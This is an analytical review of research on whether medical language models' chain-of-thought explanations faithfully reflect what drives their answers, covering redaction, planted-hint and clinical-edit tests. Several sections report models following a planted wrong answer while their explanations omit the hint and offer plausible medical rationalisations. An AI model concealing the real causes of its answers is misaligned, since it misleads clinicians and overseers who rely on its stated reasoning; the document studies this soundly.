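Nyrup and Robinson accept that a false explanation can sometimes be good. If the relatives of a coma patient believe in astrology, and the only aim is to help them tell a coherent story about his illness, then an account of the position of the stars is a good explanation. But Nyrup and Robinson add that this is hardly ever the only aim, and that a doctor who offered relatives nothing else would be paternalistic and perhaps manipulative. This seems right, and it means that a company that shows explanations to raise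 trust has to defend that aim. Physicians, patients, developers, regulators and biologists all need true information, though not always about the model. They need an explanation to be faithful to the model when they want to infer what the model did or will do.

### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, define a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. This is a simplified account whose parts correspond to causes inside the model, so that changing one of them has the effect the account predicts. "The model answers yes if the ST segment is flat and the patient is over 60" is a correct abstraction if the answers really do change in this way when someone varies the ST segment and the age. Billions of multiplications may lie in between. Barez and colleagues break the definition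 down into four conditions:

- *Causal relevance*: each stated step makes a difference to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer depends on the stated reasoning, and the reasoning isn't a rationalisation of an answer that has other causes.
- *Completeness*: the explanation discloses all the critical causes of the answer.
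- *Soundness*: the reasoning meets the standards of correct reasoning in its field, such as logic or law.

A chain of thought can fail on relevance alone. Suppose the one for the older man mentions his flat ST segment, his age and his normal cholesterol. The first two steps determine the answer, no critical cause is missing and the medical reasoning is sound, but rewriting the cholesterol sentence to say that his cholesterol is high doesn't change the answer. The irrelevant sentence is mostly harmless, unless it persuades a doctor to rely on the model for a patient whose main problem is cholesterol.

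(The negation test can be too strict. If a chain of thought cites two findings and either would have been enough, negating one at a time changes nothing, and both count as irrelevant although together they settle the answer. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that language models often have such redundant routes to an answer.)

If the chest pain and the ECG did contribute, so that the answer would have changed without them, the explanation the older man's doctor received violates only completeness. The stated reasons are real and medically reasonable, but the explanation omits the patient's age.

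Dependence is harder to isolate, and probably no one could build a case that breaches it alone. Suppose a referral letter contains the words "probable angina", the model answers yes because of them, and its chain of thought discusses the ST segment. The explanation fails dependence because the answer doesn't depend on the stated reasoning. It also fails relevance, because the sentence about the ST segment had no effect on the answer, and completeness, because it omits the words that did. Barez and colleagues likewise classify such rationalisation as a breach of all three.

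### Whether soundness belongs on the list

Suppose the model clears the younger man because "his resting ECG is normal, which rules out heart disease", and suppose it really did reach its answer this way. A normal resting ECG doesn't rule out heart disease, because many people with narrowed coronary arteries have one. The step is relevant, the answer depends on it and nothing critical is missing, so the explanation violates only soundness. It is what the man's doctor needs, because it shows her the mistake, which a sound explanation would have hidden, and she can then order an exercise test.

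Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about whether an explanation must be sound. They write that soundness is "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but a paragraph later they call the four conditions, including soundness, jointly necessary. Their first position is better. An accurate account of the pneumonia models had to include the asthma rule, and the account was valuable because it revealed that bad rule.

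Unsound text can still be evidence of unfaithfulness. In one example, a model works out one side of a triangle as 16 and then uses the correct value, 13, without comment. A reader who followed the written steps would not have reached the model's answer, so the model must have left part of its computation out of the text. A medical equivalent would be a chain of thought that miscalculates a child's dose as 400 mg and then prescribes the correct 250 mg. If the model had prescribed 400 mg, the text would have been just as unsound but quite possibly faithful. Soundness is therefore best treated as a condition on justifications, which leaves three conditions for faithfulness.

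### How much an explanation may leave out

A complete record of how a model computed a prediction would be faithful but useless. If a model has 80 layers and computes 8,000 numbers per token in each layer, a patient description of 500 tokens produces 320 million numbers. A doctor who read one per second without a break would need about ten years to finish. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) makes the same point about much simpler systems: the weights of a large linear model may show how it reached a decision, but nobody can use them to check whether the decision is right.

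Barez and colleagues therefore ask only for the *critical* causes, and set no threshold for what counts as critical. Suppose the model gives the older man a 70% probability of heart disease. If a normal cholesterol value accounts for two percentage points of that and his age accounts for forty, an explanation can leave out the cholesterol but must include his age.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think that critics have been too quick to call omissions unfaithful. They added hints to general reasoning questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and studied the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. A common test counts a chain of thought as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava would often call it incomplete instead, because a few sentences can't fully describe a computation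 spread across a whole network. To support this, they generated many chains of thought per question. For one small model, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor was close to 90%. For two others, it stayed below 50%, and generating more chains made little difference when the hint was in metadata or formatting.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting one cause doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But a doctor reads only one explanation, and a hint that changed the answer is surely critical. The disagreement is partly about the word "unfaithful", which Barez and colleagues also apply to explanations with serious omissions. It matters more to the doctor whether the omission leads her to a wrong conclusion. Zaman and Srivastava suggest a practical standard of this sort, in which an explanation has enough detail if an observer could use it to reproduce the prediction.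 This is a version of simulatability, which researchers can measure.

### How many papers take faithfulness for granted

Barez and colleagues also tried to count how often researchers treat chains of thought as evidence of how a model works. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, dated between 30 April 2024 and 5 June 2025, that mention chains of thought in the abstract and are at least eight pages long. A program extracted up to 12,000 characters from each paper, including the abstract, the conclusion and the passages around words such as "interpretability". GPT-4o then sorted the papers into five levels. Papers at the lowest level make no claim about interpretability. Papers at the next level use the word loosely, and those at the third show chains of thought to people as explanations. At the top two levels, a method or a safety argument depends on the chain of thought being faithful.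 The prompt included a good test for identifying these papers, which was to ask which of a paper's claims would become false if someone proved that chains of thought don't reflect the model's computation.

By this count, 21.7% of the papers depended on faithfulness: 18.6% for their methods and 3.1% for safety or deployment. The share was higher among the medical papers, at 14 of 35 (40%). Barez and colleagues describe medical systems whose developers call them more interpretable because the written steps follow clinical guidelines and expert knowledge.

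The overall figure of 21.7% is probably too high. Barez and colleagues classified 100 randomly chosen papers by hand, without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two sets of labels agreed to within one level for 80% of the papers, but this is a lenient measure because a one-level difference can decide whether a paper counts towards the overall figure. GPT-4o placed ten papers in the top two levels when the human annotator had placed them lower. Most of these papers used chains of thought as part of a method, for instance as a training signal, without claiming that the chains explained anything. At that rate, GPT-4o would have wrongly counted about 100 of the 217 papers, although it may also have missed some that should count.

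The medical papers went through extra automated and manual checks, so the count of 14 is more trustworthy. But with only 35 papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 56%. All 35 are about chains of thought, which makes them a poor sample of medical AI in general. The 14 papers make claims that would fail if the chains of thought in their systems were unfaithful, but the count doesn't show that they were.

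### Shortcuts, afterthoughts and unused citations

A model may get a diagnosis right by copying it from similar cases in its training data, and then explain it with textbook medicine. Barez and colleagues discuss this case as an objection to their view, since the explanation is unfaithful but still helps the doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. They answer that it encourages too much trust and can hide systematic errors. Both points hold. The textbook explanation may be useful for this patient, but the doctor can't tell from it that the model may misdiagnose the next patient, who resembles the same published cases but has one laboratory value that points to another disease.

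A faithful explanation may not have served the first patient better. As Fok points out, a person who sees that the model had a bad reason may reject a correct answer. Even if she doesn't reject it, she has to solve the problem from scratch, so she has saved no time. She does learn not to treat the model's agreement as a second opinion.

A sound justification that the model writes after its answer raises a different problem, because it can't have influenced that answer. If causal dependence required the answer to depend on the written sentences, every such explanation would be unfaithful, including "the answer would have been no if he had been 45", which may be exactly right. That requirement fits chains of thought, because they come before the answer. For later explanations, it makes more sense to ask whether the answer depended on the factors they name. Barez and colleagues allow for this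 when they summarize a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. An explanation written after the answer can therefore be faithful, but someone has to vary the factors it names to find out whether it is.

Citations are also easy to misread. Suppose a model recommends a drug and cites a guideline that does recommend it. The doctor can use the citation to check the advice. She may also infer that the model took the advice from the guideline, which may be false even though the citation is accurate, because the model might have recommended the same drug without any guideline. One could test this by giving the model an altered guideline that advises against the drug. If the recommendation stays the same, the model wasn't relying on the guideline.

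For the current patient, a citation the model didn't rely on can be nearly as good as one it did. Fok gives the example of a model that says where Einstein was born and highlights a sentence from a trusted source. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence, however the model arrived at it. Whether the model relied on the citation matters more when the source is a treatment guideline that later changes, because a model that never relied on the guideline may keep recommending the old drug. Medical citations also tend to be less conclusive than the sentence about Einstein. A guideline may recommend a drug for most people with high blood pressure without settling whether it suits a patient with failing kidneys.

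### What a rubric for clinical reasoning can grade

Medical schools have long graded written reasoning, and researchers now apply similar methods to language models. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews these tools. Assessors use one of them, IDEA, to score a trainee's notes on the case summary, the possible diagnoses, the explanation of the reasoning and the alternatives considered. MedR-Bench compares language models' written reasoning with reference reasoning drawn from reports of 1,453 patient cases. The educational tools are generally based on the assumption that what people write is a meaningful account of how they reasoned, which is questionable even for trainees and needs testing for language models.

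The three researchers also propose their own scheme in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026). Raters give scores from 1 to 5 in seven areas, including factual accuracy, reasoning, the handling of uncertainty and safety. A plausible finding that isn't in the patient's notes counts as unsupported. Invalid reasoning gets a low score even if the diagnosis is correct, and high scores elsewhere can't cancel a safety-critical error. Nobody has yet tested whether raters who use the rubric agree with each other.

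Jiang and colleagues grade what they call "expressed" reasoning, and they state that a high score doesn't show that the written reasoning produced the answer. Refining the rubric couldn't change this, because raters see only the text. Two models could write identical explanations for the older man, both mentioning his age, yet only one might change its answer when given the younger man's profile. Raters would have to give both explanations the same score, even though only one model used the patient's age. Telling the models apart requires changing the evidence or the stated reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In their review, Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study that had done this by removing reasoning steps one at a time.

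Reading an explanation can sometimes show that it is unfaithful, as with the dose that changes from 400 to 250 mg without comment. Rubrics also catch faults that a test of faithfulness would miss. For example, a model could omit an urgent referral from both its reasoning and its advice, and its explanation would still be faithful. In an experiment described in the review, models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only about 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones.

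### When a checkable justification is enough

A doctor who only has to decide about one patient may not care how the model got its answer. Fok defends a general version of this view, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation, and that for a single decision this matters more than faithfulness. Suppose a model claims that there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Finding a path can take a long time, but a person can check the drawn path in seconds by following it, regardless of how the model found it.

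Fok's evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, people who received an AI's advice with an explanation clearly did better than either the people or the AI alone, and in all five the explanation let them check the answer. In the other 24, which showed no such clear gain, the explanation did not let people check the answer. The pattern is striking, but Fok sorted results that were already public, and what counts as checkable is partly a matter of judgement. The five successes came from tasks like trivia, mazes and multiple-choice questions, not from patient care.

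The maze also shows the limits of checking an explanation. If the drawn path runs through a wall, there may still be another way out. Similarly, a bad argument for heart disease doesn't show that the patient is healthy. Fok then imagines a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. A path to one exit no longer helps much, because one would need to compare it with the paths to the other two. A justification for one drug is similarly limited when the doctor has to choose the best of several. It would help if the model set out the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and left the decision to the doctor, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From Plausible to Actionable*.

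Fok thinks that explanations in medicine usually don't allow verification. This is true for many tasks, because no explanation lets a doctor check today whether a patient will have a heart attack within ten years. It is too pessimistic for others, since the clinician in Nairobi could put a stethoscope to the infant's chest. Even when a doctor can confirm every reason the model gives, the answer may still be wrong, because the model may have left out a finding that counts against it. Verification also depends on the reader. As Herrewijnen and colleagues note, technical terms may convince a layperson where a doctor would recognise flawed reasoning or an invented fact. A patient at home with a chatbot may therefore be unable to check a justification that a doctor could check in a clinic.

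Herrewijnen and colleagues want people to evaluate a model's self-explanations as arguments, rather than treat them as reports on its workings. They also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". It is hard to hold both views without qualification, because a doctor can safely act on what she has confirmed herself, as with the infant's heart murmur, even if the model's explanation is unfaithful. Their warning is correct for actions that rest on a belief about the model, such as correcting an entry in the record to get a better answer, or deciding how far to trust the model's next answer.

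Fok limits the argument to a single decision, and grants that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do. Doctors who use a tool every day learn about it this way. A cardiologist who has read fifty explanations that cite a flat ST segment will expect the model to react to the same finding in a 35-year-old woman. If age was also influencing the answers, the model may miss her disease. The cardiologist could have found all fifty justifications correct and still not have anticipated the error.

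## Testing whether a medical model's stated reasoning drives its answer

Researchers began testing the stated reasoning of language models in 2023, on general questions. Miles Turpin and colleagues added irrelevant cues to the prompt. Models rarely mentioned these cues in their chains of thought, even when the cues had changed the answer. Tamera Lanham and colleagues shortened, paraphrased or corrupted the chain of thought itself, and the answer often stayed the same. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues planted hints in the prompts of newer models trained to reason at length. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hints only 39% of the time, as Young (2026) recounts in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. These are all perturbation tests, in which researchers change the input or the stated reasoning and record whether the answer changes. Medical versions followed in 2025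 and 2026.

### Redacting the findings a model cites

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 multiple-choice questions to three commercial models: ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to choose an answer and list up to five reasoning steps, each with a short, exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quoted passage at a time in the question with "REDACTED" and asked the model again. This tested whether the answer depended on the part of the question that a step quoted, without editing the reasoning itself.

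They report three measures, each averaged over questions:

- *Causal density* is the share of a model's steps whose redaction changes its answer.
- *Damage* covers only the questions the model got right at first. It is the share of redactions that make the answer wrong.
- *Rescue* covers only the questions the model got wrong at first. It is the share of redactions that make the answer right.

Causal density was about 0.10 for all three models, so roughly nine in ten redactions left the answer unchanged. The researchers' own example suggests a harmless reason, which is that the question can repeat the redacted information. The example describes a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, pale skin and silver hair, whose blood smear shows white blood cells with large, microbe-filled cavities. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The model's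 first step quotes "recurrent bacterial infections", but when those words are redacted, the next sentence of the question still mentions that the boy has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the infections.

Even a clean redaction would have the same weakness as negating one step at a time, because exam questions usually contain several findings that point to the same diagnosis. Here the silver hair and the blood smear might each be enough. Afolabi and colleagues accept that redacting one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter. They also worry that the word "REDACTED" might itself disturb the model, and would like to see a test with a neutral placeholder. That test would be worth running, but a disturbance would normally make more answers change, so it can't explain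 why so few did.

They also claim that redactions improved predictions more often than they harmed them. Damage minus rescue was negative for every model (−0.28 for ChatGPT, −0.16 for Gemini and −0.04 for Claude), though only ChatGPT's confidence interval excludes zero. If removing the evidence for a step tends to improve predictions, the step can hardly have been the reason for the answer.

The claim doesn't survive a little arithmetic. ChatGPT got 92% of the questions right at first and 90% after redaction, which gives two equations:

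0.92 × (1 − damage) + 0.08 × rescue = 0.90

damage − rescue = −0.28

The solution is a damage rate of about 0.05 and a rescue rate of about 0.33. In 100 redactions, spread evenly over the questions, about 4.6 turned a right answer into a wrong one (0.92 × 5.05), and about 2.6 did the reverse (0.08 × 33). Redaction therefore harmed more answers than it rescued, as it must have if accuracy fell. The two rates give the opposite impression because damage is a share of the 92 questions in 100 that ChatGPT got right, while rescue is a share of the eight it got wrong.

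These figures are approximate. The inputs are rounded, and the published rates for ChatGPT, 0.05 and 0.31, differ by 0.26 and not by the reported 0.28. But the other two models show the same pattern. With their published rates, 100 redactions would have spoiled about nine right answers and corrected two wrong ones for Claude, and spoiled eight and corrected two for Gemini. (The paper's text puts the fall in Claude's accuracy at one percentage point and its appendix at eight. The damage and rescue rates fit eight.)

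Chance could also help explain the rescue rate of a third. Models are often unsure about the questions they get wrong, so they might have answered some of them correctly on a second try with nothing redacted. The researchers used the models' default settings, which allow answers to vary between runs, and didn't measure how often an answer changed when they repeated the same question.

### Why wrong answers seem better explained

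Chance matters even more in a larger test of the same kind. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 MedQA questions and name the key clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed the explicit mentions of one concept at a time from the question and asked it again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer.

The share was 21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones, which Bolla and colleagues call a correctness paradox. They suspect that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and then supply plausible reasons. The share was also lower for questions on which a model gave the same answer every time (a rank correlation of −0.47), and it rose with the difficulty of the question.

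The difference between easy and hard questions may have a simpler explanation. An easy question tends to contain several good clues, so removing one makes no difference. On a hard question, the model may be close to guessing, so any change to the text can change its answer. Suppose a model answers A in 60% of runs and B in the other 40%. If someone asks it the same question twice, the two answers will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The test would credit this model with naming the true causes of its answer about half the time, even though no clue had been removed. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, scored 0.90 on the questions where its answers varied most, but that score probably reflects how unsure it was rather than how honest its explanations were.

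In the worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed heart, and GPT-4o-mini's five concepts include "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism". Bolla and colleagues count both as causes of the answer. But DiGeorge syndrome is the model's own diagnosis and doesn't appear in the case as they print it, so it is unclear what they removed.

They also warn that agreement between models is a poor sign of sound reasoning, because pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. The warning is reasonable, but the 8.8% figure is weak support for it, because even a single model's lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14% when they asked it the same question repeatedly. Much of the disagreement may come from different names for the same finding.

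Both tests remove only what the model cites, so neither can detect a cause that the model leaves out, such as the older man's age in the heart-disease example. In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) addressed this by changing or removing each important concept in a question, whether or not the explanation mentioned it, and measuring how much the answers shifted over 25 runs. They then correlated these effects with the importance the explanation gave each concept. The score ranges from 1, when the explanation stresses exactly what moved the answer, to −1, when it stresses the opposite.

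Three models scored between 0.17 and 0.29 for faithfulness on MedQA. The test is better designed and the scores are low, but it covered only 20 questions and all three 90% intervals include zero. The ranking of models and prompts is even less certain. Asking for the explanation after the answer seemed to make GPT-4.1-mini less faithful and a small Llama model more faithful, but this difference could easily be noise.

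### Planting a wrong answer in the prompt

The other main experiment by Afolabi and colleagues is simpler, and its result is harder to explain away. They took the same 100 questions and added a line to each saying that a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose the planted answer in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%, and Gemini's from 87% to 13%.

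The explanations mostly left this out. Each model had to explain its reasoning in two to four sentences. The researchers searched these explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint" and found none from ChatGPT or Gemini. Claude mentioned the hint in 51 of 100 explanations, but it followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time whether it mentioned it or not. When the hint was correct, Claude never mentioned it. Claude may have mentioned the hint only when it conflicted with the medical evidence.

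It was understandable for the model to follow the hint. Most students would be influenced by a line in an exam question that gave the correct answer, and developers train these models to take the user's text seriously. The problem is that the explanation doesn't mention the hint, so someone who read only the explanation would find a short medical argument for a wrong diagnosis and not know that the model had been told what to answer. In a clinic, the planted line might be a colleague's mistaken guess in the referral letter.

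One cue had no such effect. Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three solved examples in which the correct answer was always option B, followed by a question whose correct answer was elsewhere. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. None of the explanations mentioned the position of the answers, but there was nothing to confess. Turpin and colleagues had found older models susceptible to this sort of pattern, so results from 2023 can't simply be carried over to later models. (The three models tested here date from 2025 and have successors of their own.)

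How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions with seven kinds of misleading hint. Some hints imitated a user's suggestion or a clinical guideline, and others hid the answer in structured data or reminded the model of an earlier reply. When a hint changed the answer, QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason, acknowledged it in up to 84% of cases, and GPT-4o in only 20% to 30%. For hints in structured data and reminders of an earlier reply, the average across models was below 10%. The low rate for structured data is worrying because hospital software gives models a lot of structured data that no clinician reads.

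Ji and colleagues also report a trade-off between accuracy and safety, where safety combines resisting hints with disclosing their influence. The correlation is −0.53, but with only seven models it could well be chance. GPT-4o resisted hints better than the open models did but was among the worst at disclosing the ones it followed, which fits Claude's behaviour. Resistance and disclosure seem to be separate properties, so a developer who improves one may not improve the other.

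In radiology, a misleading cue can also appear in the image. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) tested six models that take both images and text by altering chest X-rays and the questions about them. Cues in the text shifted the explanations more than cues in the image. Commercial models scored 25.0% on attributing the answer to its causes and open models scored 1.4%, although some open models were as accurate as the commercial ones. A model could also acknowledge a planted cue without grounding its explanation properly. The study's scoring agreed well with four radiologists on attribution, but hardly at all on whether the tone was suitably confident.

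### What counts as admitting a hint

Percentages like these depend heavily on the scoring method. Young collected 10,276 cases in which 12 open models, answering general-knowledge and science questions, had switched to a wrong answer after a hint. He then scored the same chains of thought in three ways. A list of 38 search patterns found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to check the cases the list missed raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to decide whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, found an acknowledgement in 69.7%.

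The scorers disagreed more on some types of hint than they did overall. When the hint was somebody's opinion, the list with the panel counted 97% of the chains as open about it, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 54%. A chain can mention that a professor favours B, then give other reasons for B as if the professor's opinion had no influence. The list with the panel accepts that mention as sufficient, but Claude Sonnet 4 does not. The choice of scorer also changed which model looked best, with Qwen3.5-27B ranking first of the 12 by one method and seventh by another.

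The 84% for QwQ-32B and the 51% for Claude aren't comparable, because Ji and colleagues had a language model judge the chains, while Afolabi and colleagues used search patterns. Those patterns all contain some form of the word "hint", so a sentence like "the question states that B is correct" would not have counted as mentioning the hint. Afolabi and colleagues found no errors in the sample they checked by hand, but they describe their rates as lower bounds. In Young's data, adding the panel to the search patterns raised one model's rate from 38% to 67%. ChatGPT and Gemini may therefore have mentioned the hints somewhat more often than the zeros suggest, but the scoring error would have to be very large for their true rates to be reassuring.

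Zaman and Srivastava, who argued that omitting a hint can make a chain of thought incomplete without making it false, also object that hint tests show only whether the chain discloses the hint, not whether it helped produce the answer. A chain may have helped produce the answer even if it never mentions the hint.

To test this, they separated two routes by which a hint can act. Suppose a model sees a question without a hint, writes a chain of thought in favour of A, and gives B a probability of 10%. With a hint towards B, it writes a different chain that argues for B and doesn't mention the hint. Now someone takes this second chain and puts it after the original question, from which the hint is absent. If the probability of B rises to 40%, the chain accounts for an increase of 30 percentage points by itself. This is the indirect effect. To find the direct effect, one does the opposite: add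 the hint to the question but keep the old chain that favours A. In symbols, where *p* is the probability of the hinted answer,

indirect effect = *p*(question, new chain) − *p*(question, old chain)

direct effect = *p*(question + hint, old chain) − *p*(question, old chain)

When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all nine combinations of three small models and three sets of general reasoning questions. When the hint was in metadata, the direct effect was usually larger. They also replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. When the original chain never mentioned the hint, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one.

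This is good evidence that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still contribute to the answer. The language model used to detect mentions of the hint was poor at it, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, but the results held for the chains that contained no hint words. Nobody has yet repeated the analysis with medical questions or with the large commercial models.

This offers a doctor little reassurance, however. If the hint caused the model to write an argument for B, and that argument then made B more likely, the argument she reads is one of the causes of the answer. But she still doesn't know that the model would have argued for A if a colleague hadn't guessed B in the referral letter. Such a chain of thought can meet the causal relevance condition that Barez and colleagues set for a faithful explanation and still fail their completeness condition.

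### How physicians and laypeople rated the same models

Patients can't run these tests. They see one answer and decide whether to believe it. In their last experiment, Afolabi and colleagues had each of the three models write a short reply to each of 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a forum where people ask doctors medical questions. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

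The physicians rated ChatGPT highest for medical accuracy, at 4.0 against 3.7 for Claude and 3.5 for Gemini. The gap in completeness was wider, at 4.2 against 3.2 and 3.0, though a cap on the length of Claude's replies may have lowered its completeness score. They also rated ChatGPT's replies as the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople trusted all three about equally, with averages between 3.8 and 4.0, but found ChatGPT's advice easier to act on. The researchers' summary, which describes uniformly favourable ratings, omits this difference.

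Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate or complete, with a correlation of about −0.37 for each rating. They tended to trust Gemini's replies more when physicians rated them as more accurate. These links are tentative. The researchers computed 45 such correlations, and about two would pass the usual threshold by chance. The raters also agreed only moderately, and most of the laypeople were in their twenties.

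The physicians in Afolabi and colleagues' study rated qualities they could judge from the text, such as accuracy, urgency and logical consistency. These ratings don't measure faithfulness, although the paper presents them as expert judgements of it and compares them with public trust. A reply that followed a planted hint without mentioning it could still score well on logical consistency. The comparison does suggest that lay trust barely changes with differences in quality that physicians can see, so it is unlikely to change when an explanation omits what caused the answer, which even physicians can't see.

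### Changing the patient

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical facts rather than planting an artificial hint. They tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions, using 13 kinds of edit to the question and 17 to the chain of thought. Some question edits changed the patient's age or sex, turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or swapped "mild" for "severe".

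In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. The model chose acetazolamide, and its explanation was that this drug treats and prevents altitude sickness. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease, which develops in people who live at high altitude for years. The model again chose acetazolamide, and its chain of thought still discussed acute mountain sickness.

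Xu and colleagues call this decoupling: the chain of thought doesn't mention the new detail, and the answer stays the same. For the 11 models whose chains they could read, they made 10,615 edits to age, sex, negation or severity, with these results:

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain of thought doesn't mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

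The headline decoupling rate of 72.9% doesn't depend much on how mentions are identified. The researchers' rule looked for the new word itself, and when one of the authors checked a sample of the mentions it found, half weren't real. When a language model was used to judge the meaning of each reasoning chain instead, the rate was 74.3%.

The interpretation is less secure. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. So in nearly all cases the model was right not to change its answer, and the only criticism left is that the chain didn't mention the new detail. But a good doctor's explanation might also leave out a patient's sex if it had no bearing on which antibiotic he needed. And if the model's answer didn't depend on the detail, a faithful explanation should leave it out. Even the mountain sickness chain may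 have been faithful in one sense, because the model seems to have mistaken the question for the familiar one about acute sickness, and the text shows that mistake.

Xu and colleagues call a chain of reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer. They distinguish this from the stronger claim that the chain misdescribes what did drive the answer. They argue that decoupling adds to the case that a chain is decorative when combined with their other tests, in which they edited the chain or left it out.

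In 16.6% of cases (the bottom right corner of the table), the edit changed the answer but the chain of thought didn't mention the edited detail, as with the two men who differ only in age. The edits changed the answer in 19.5% of cases, so the stated reasoning left out the edited detail in about 85% of those (16.6 out of 19.5). This is a much more direct sign of unfaithful explanations than the headline figure, and the same objection doesn't apply, because the detail did make a difference. Some of the changes will have come from the wording rather than the medical content, since small models can be sensitive to trivial edits, but even then the stated medical reasons didn't fully explain the answer.

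The clinicians reviewed 75 questions on which an edit had changed the answer. One judged 17% of the new answers clinically harmful and the other 33%, with ten answers judged harmful by both. In one of the harmful cases, a model stopped treating apparent sepsis as urgent after an edit changed the patient's age or sex.

It is unclear how far this applies to the models that doctors use. The 11 models are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and some are weak. Meditron-7B got 24% of the questions right, about the same as guessing, and two others wrote reasoning chains of only about 21 words, too short to mention much. The edits could also be crude. The rule for changing ages turned a patient between 18 and 60 into a child of 5 or 12, or an adult of 75 or 85, regardless of the rest of the case.

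The other three models were commercial ones: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. For these, the researchers had saved only the letter of each answer after an edit, so they couldn't compute a decoupling rate. They relied on a score that rewards a model for changing its answer after meaningful edits and for keeping it after trivial ones:

score = 0.5 × (share changed after meaningful edits) + 0.5 × (1 − share changed after trivial edits)

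All three scored between 0.50 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected of a model that didn't distinguish between the two kinds of edit. These scores are consistent with decoupling, as Xu and colleagues say, but they are little evidence for it. Almost none of the meaningful edits made the original answer wrong, so a perfect doctor would rarely change her answer after either kind of edit and would also score about 0.5.

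### Editing the reasoning or leaving it out

Editing the chain of thought comes closest to testing whether the text drives the answer. Xu and colleagues kept the question the same and edited the model's chain of thought by cutting it in half, deleting a step, changing a number, inserting an irrelevant sentence or swapping two steps. They then had the model continue from the edited text. In 11 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. Seven models became slightly more accurate, but only two of these gains were statistically significant.

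Accuracy can hide changes in a model's answers, because right answers lost and wrong answers corrected can cancel out, as some did in ChatGPT's redaction results. This doesn't explain the results for at least one model, Qwen2.5-14B, whose answer changed in at most 1% of cases under several kinds of edit. But many of the edits were small. The rule for changing a number picks any number in the chain of reasoning, even the 2 in "Step 2", and shifts it by at most seven. The model also still had the whole question and could work out the answer again. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the model never uses its stated reasoning.

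Xu and colleagues also measured how often an answer stayed the same when they cut the reasoning chain short. For the two models trained to reason at length, the figure was 93%. However, an answer counted if it stayed the same after any one of three cuts, and the mildest cut left three quarters of the chain in place.

Their simplest test may be the most informative. They compared nine open models' accuracy with and without a chain of thought, and the median difference was 0.4 percentage points in favour of answering directly. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, found something similar with 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages. They asked each model to give only the answer, and separately to reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points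 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1, while weaker models lost more. The loss also grew with the length of the reasoning, even when Wu and colleagues compared both methods on the same items.

This supports the best defense of chain of thought, which is that damaging the chain shouldn't change an answer the model can reach without it. Many of the tasks in Wu and colleagues' collection consist of finding drug names in a note or assigning a diagnostic code, and a person wouldn't need to write out her reasoning for those either. The result might be different for problems that the model can solve only by writing down intermediate steps.

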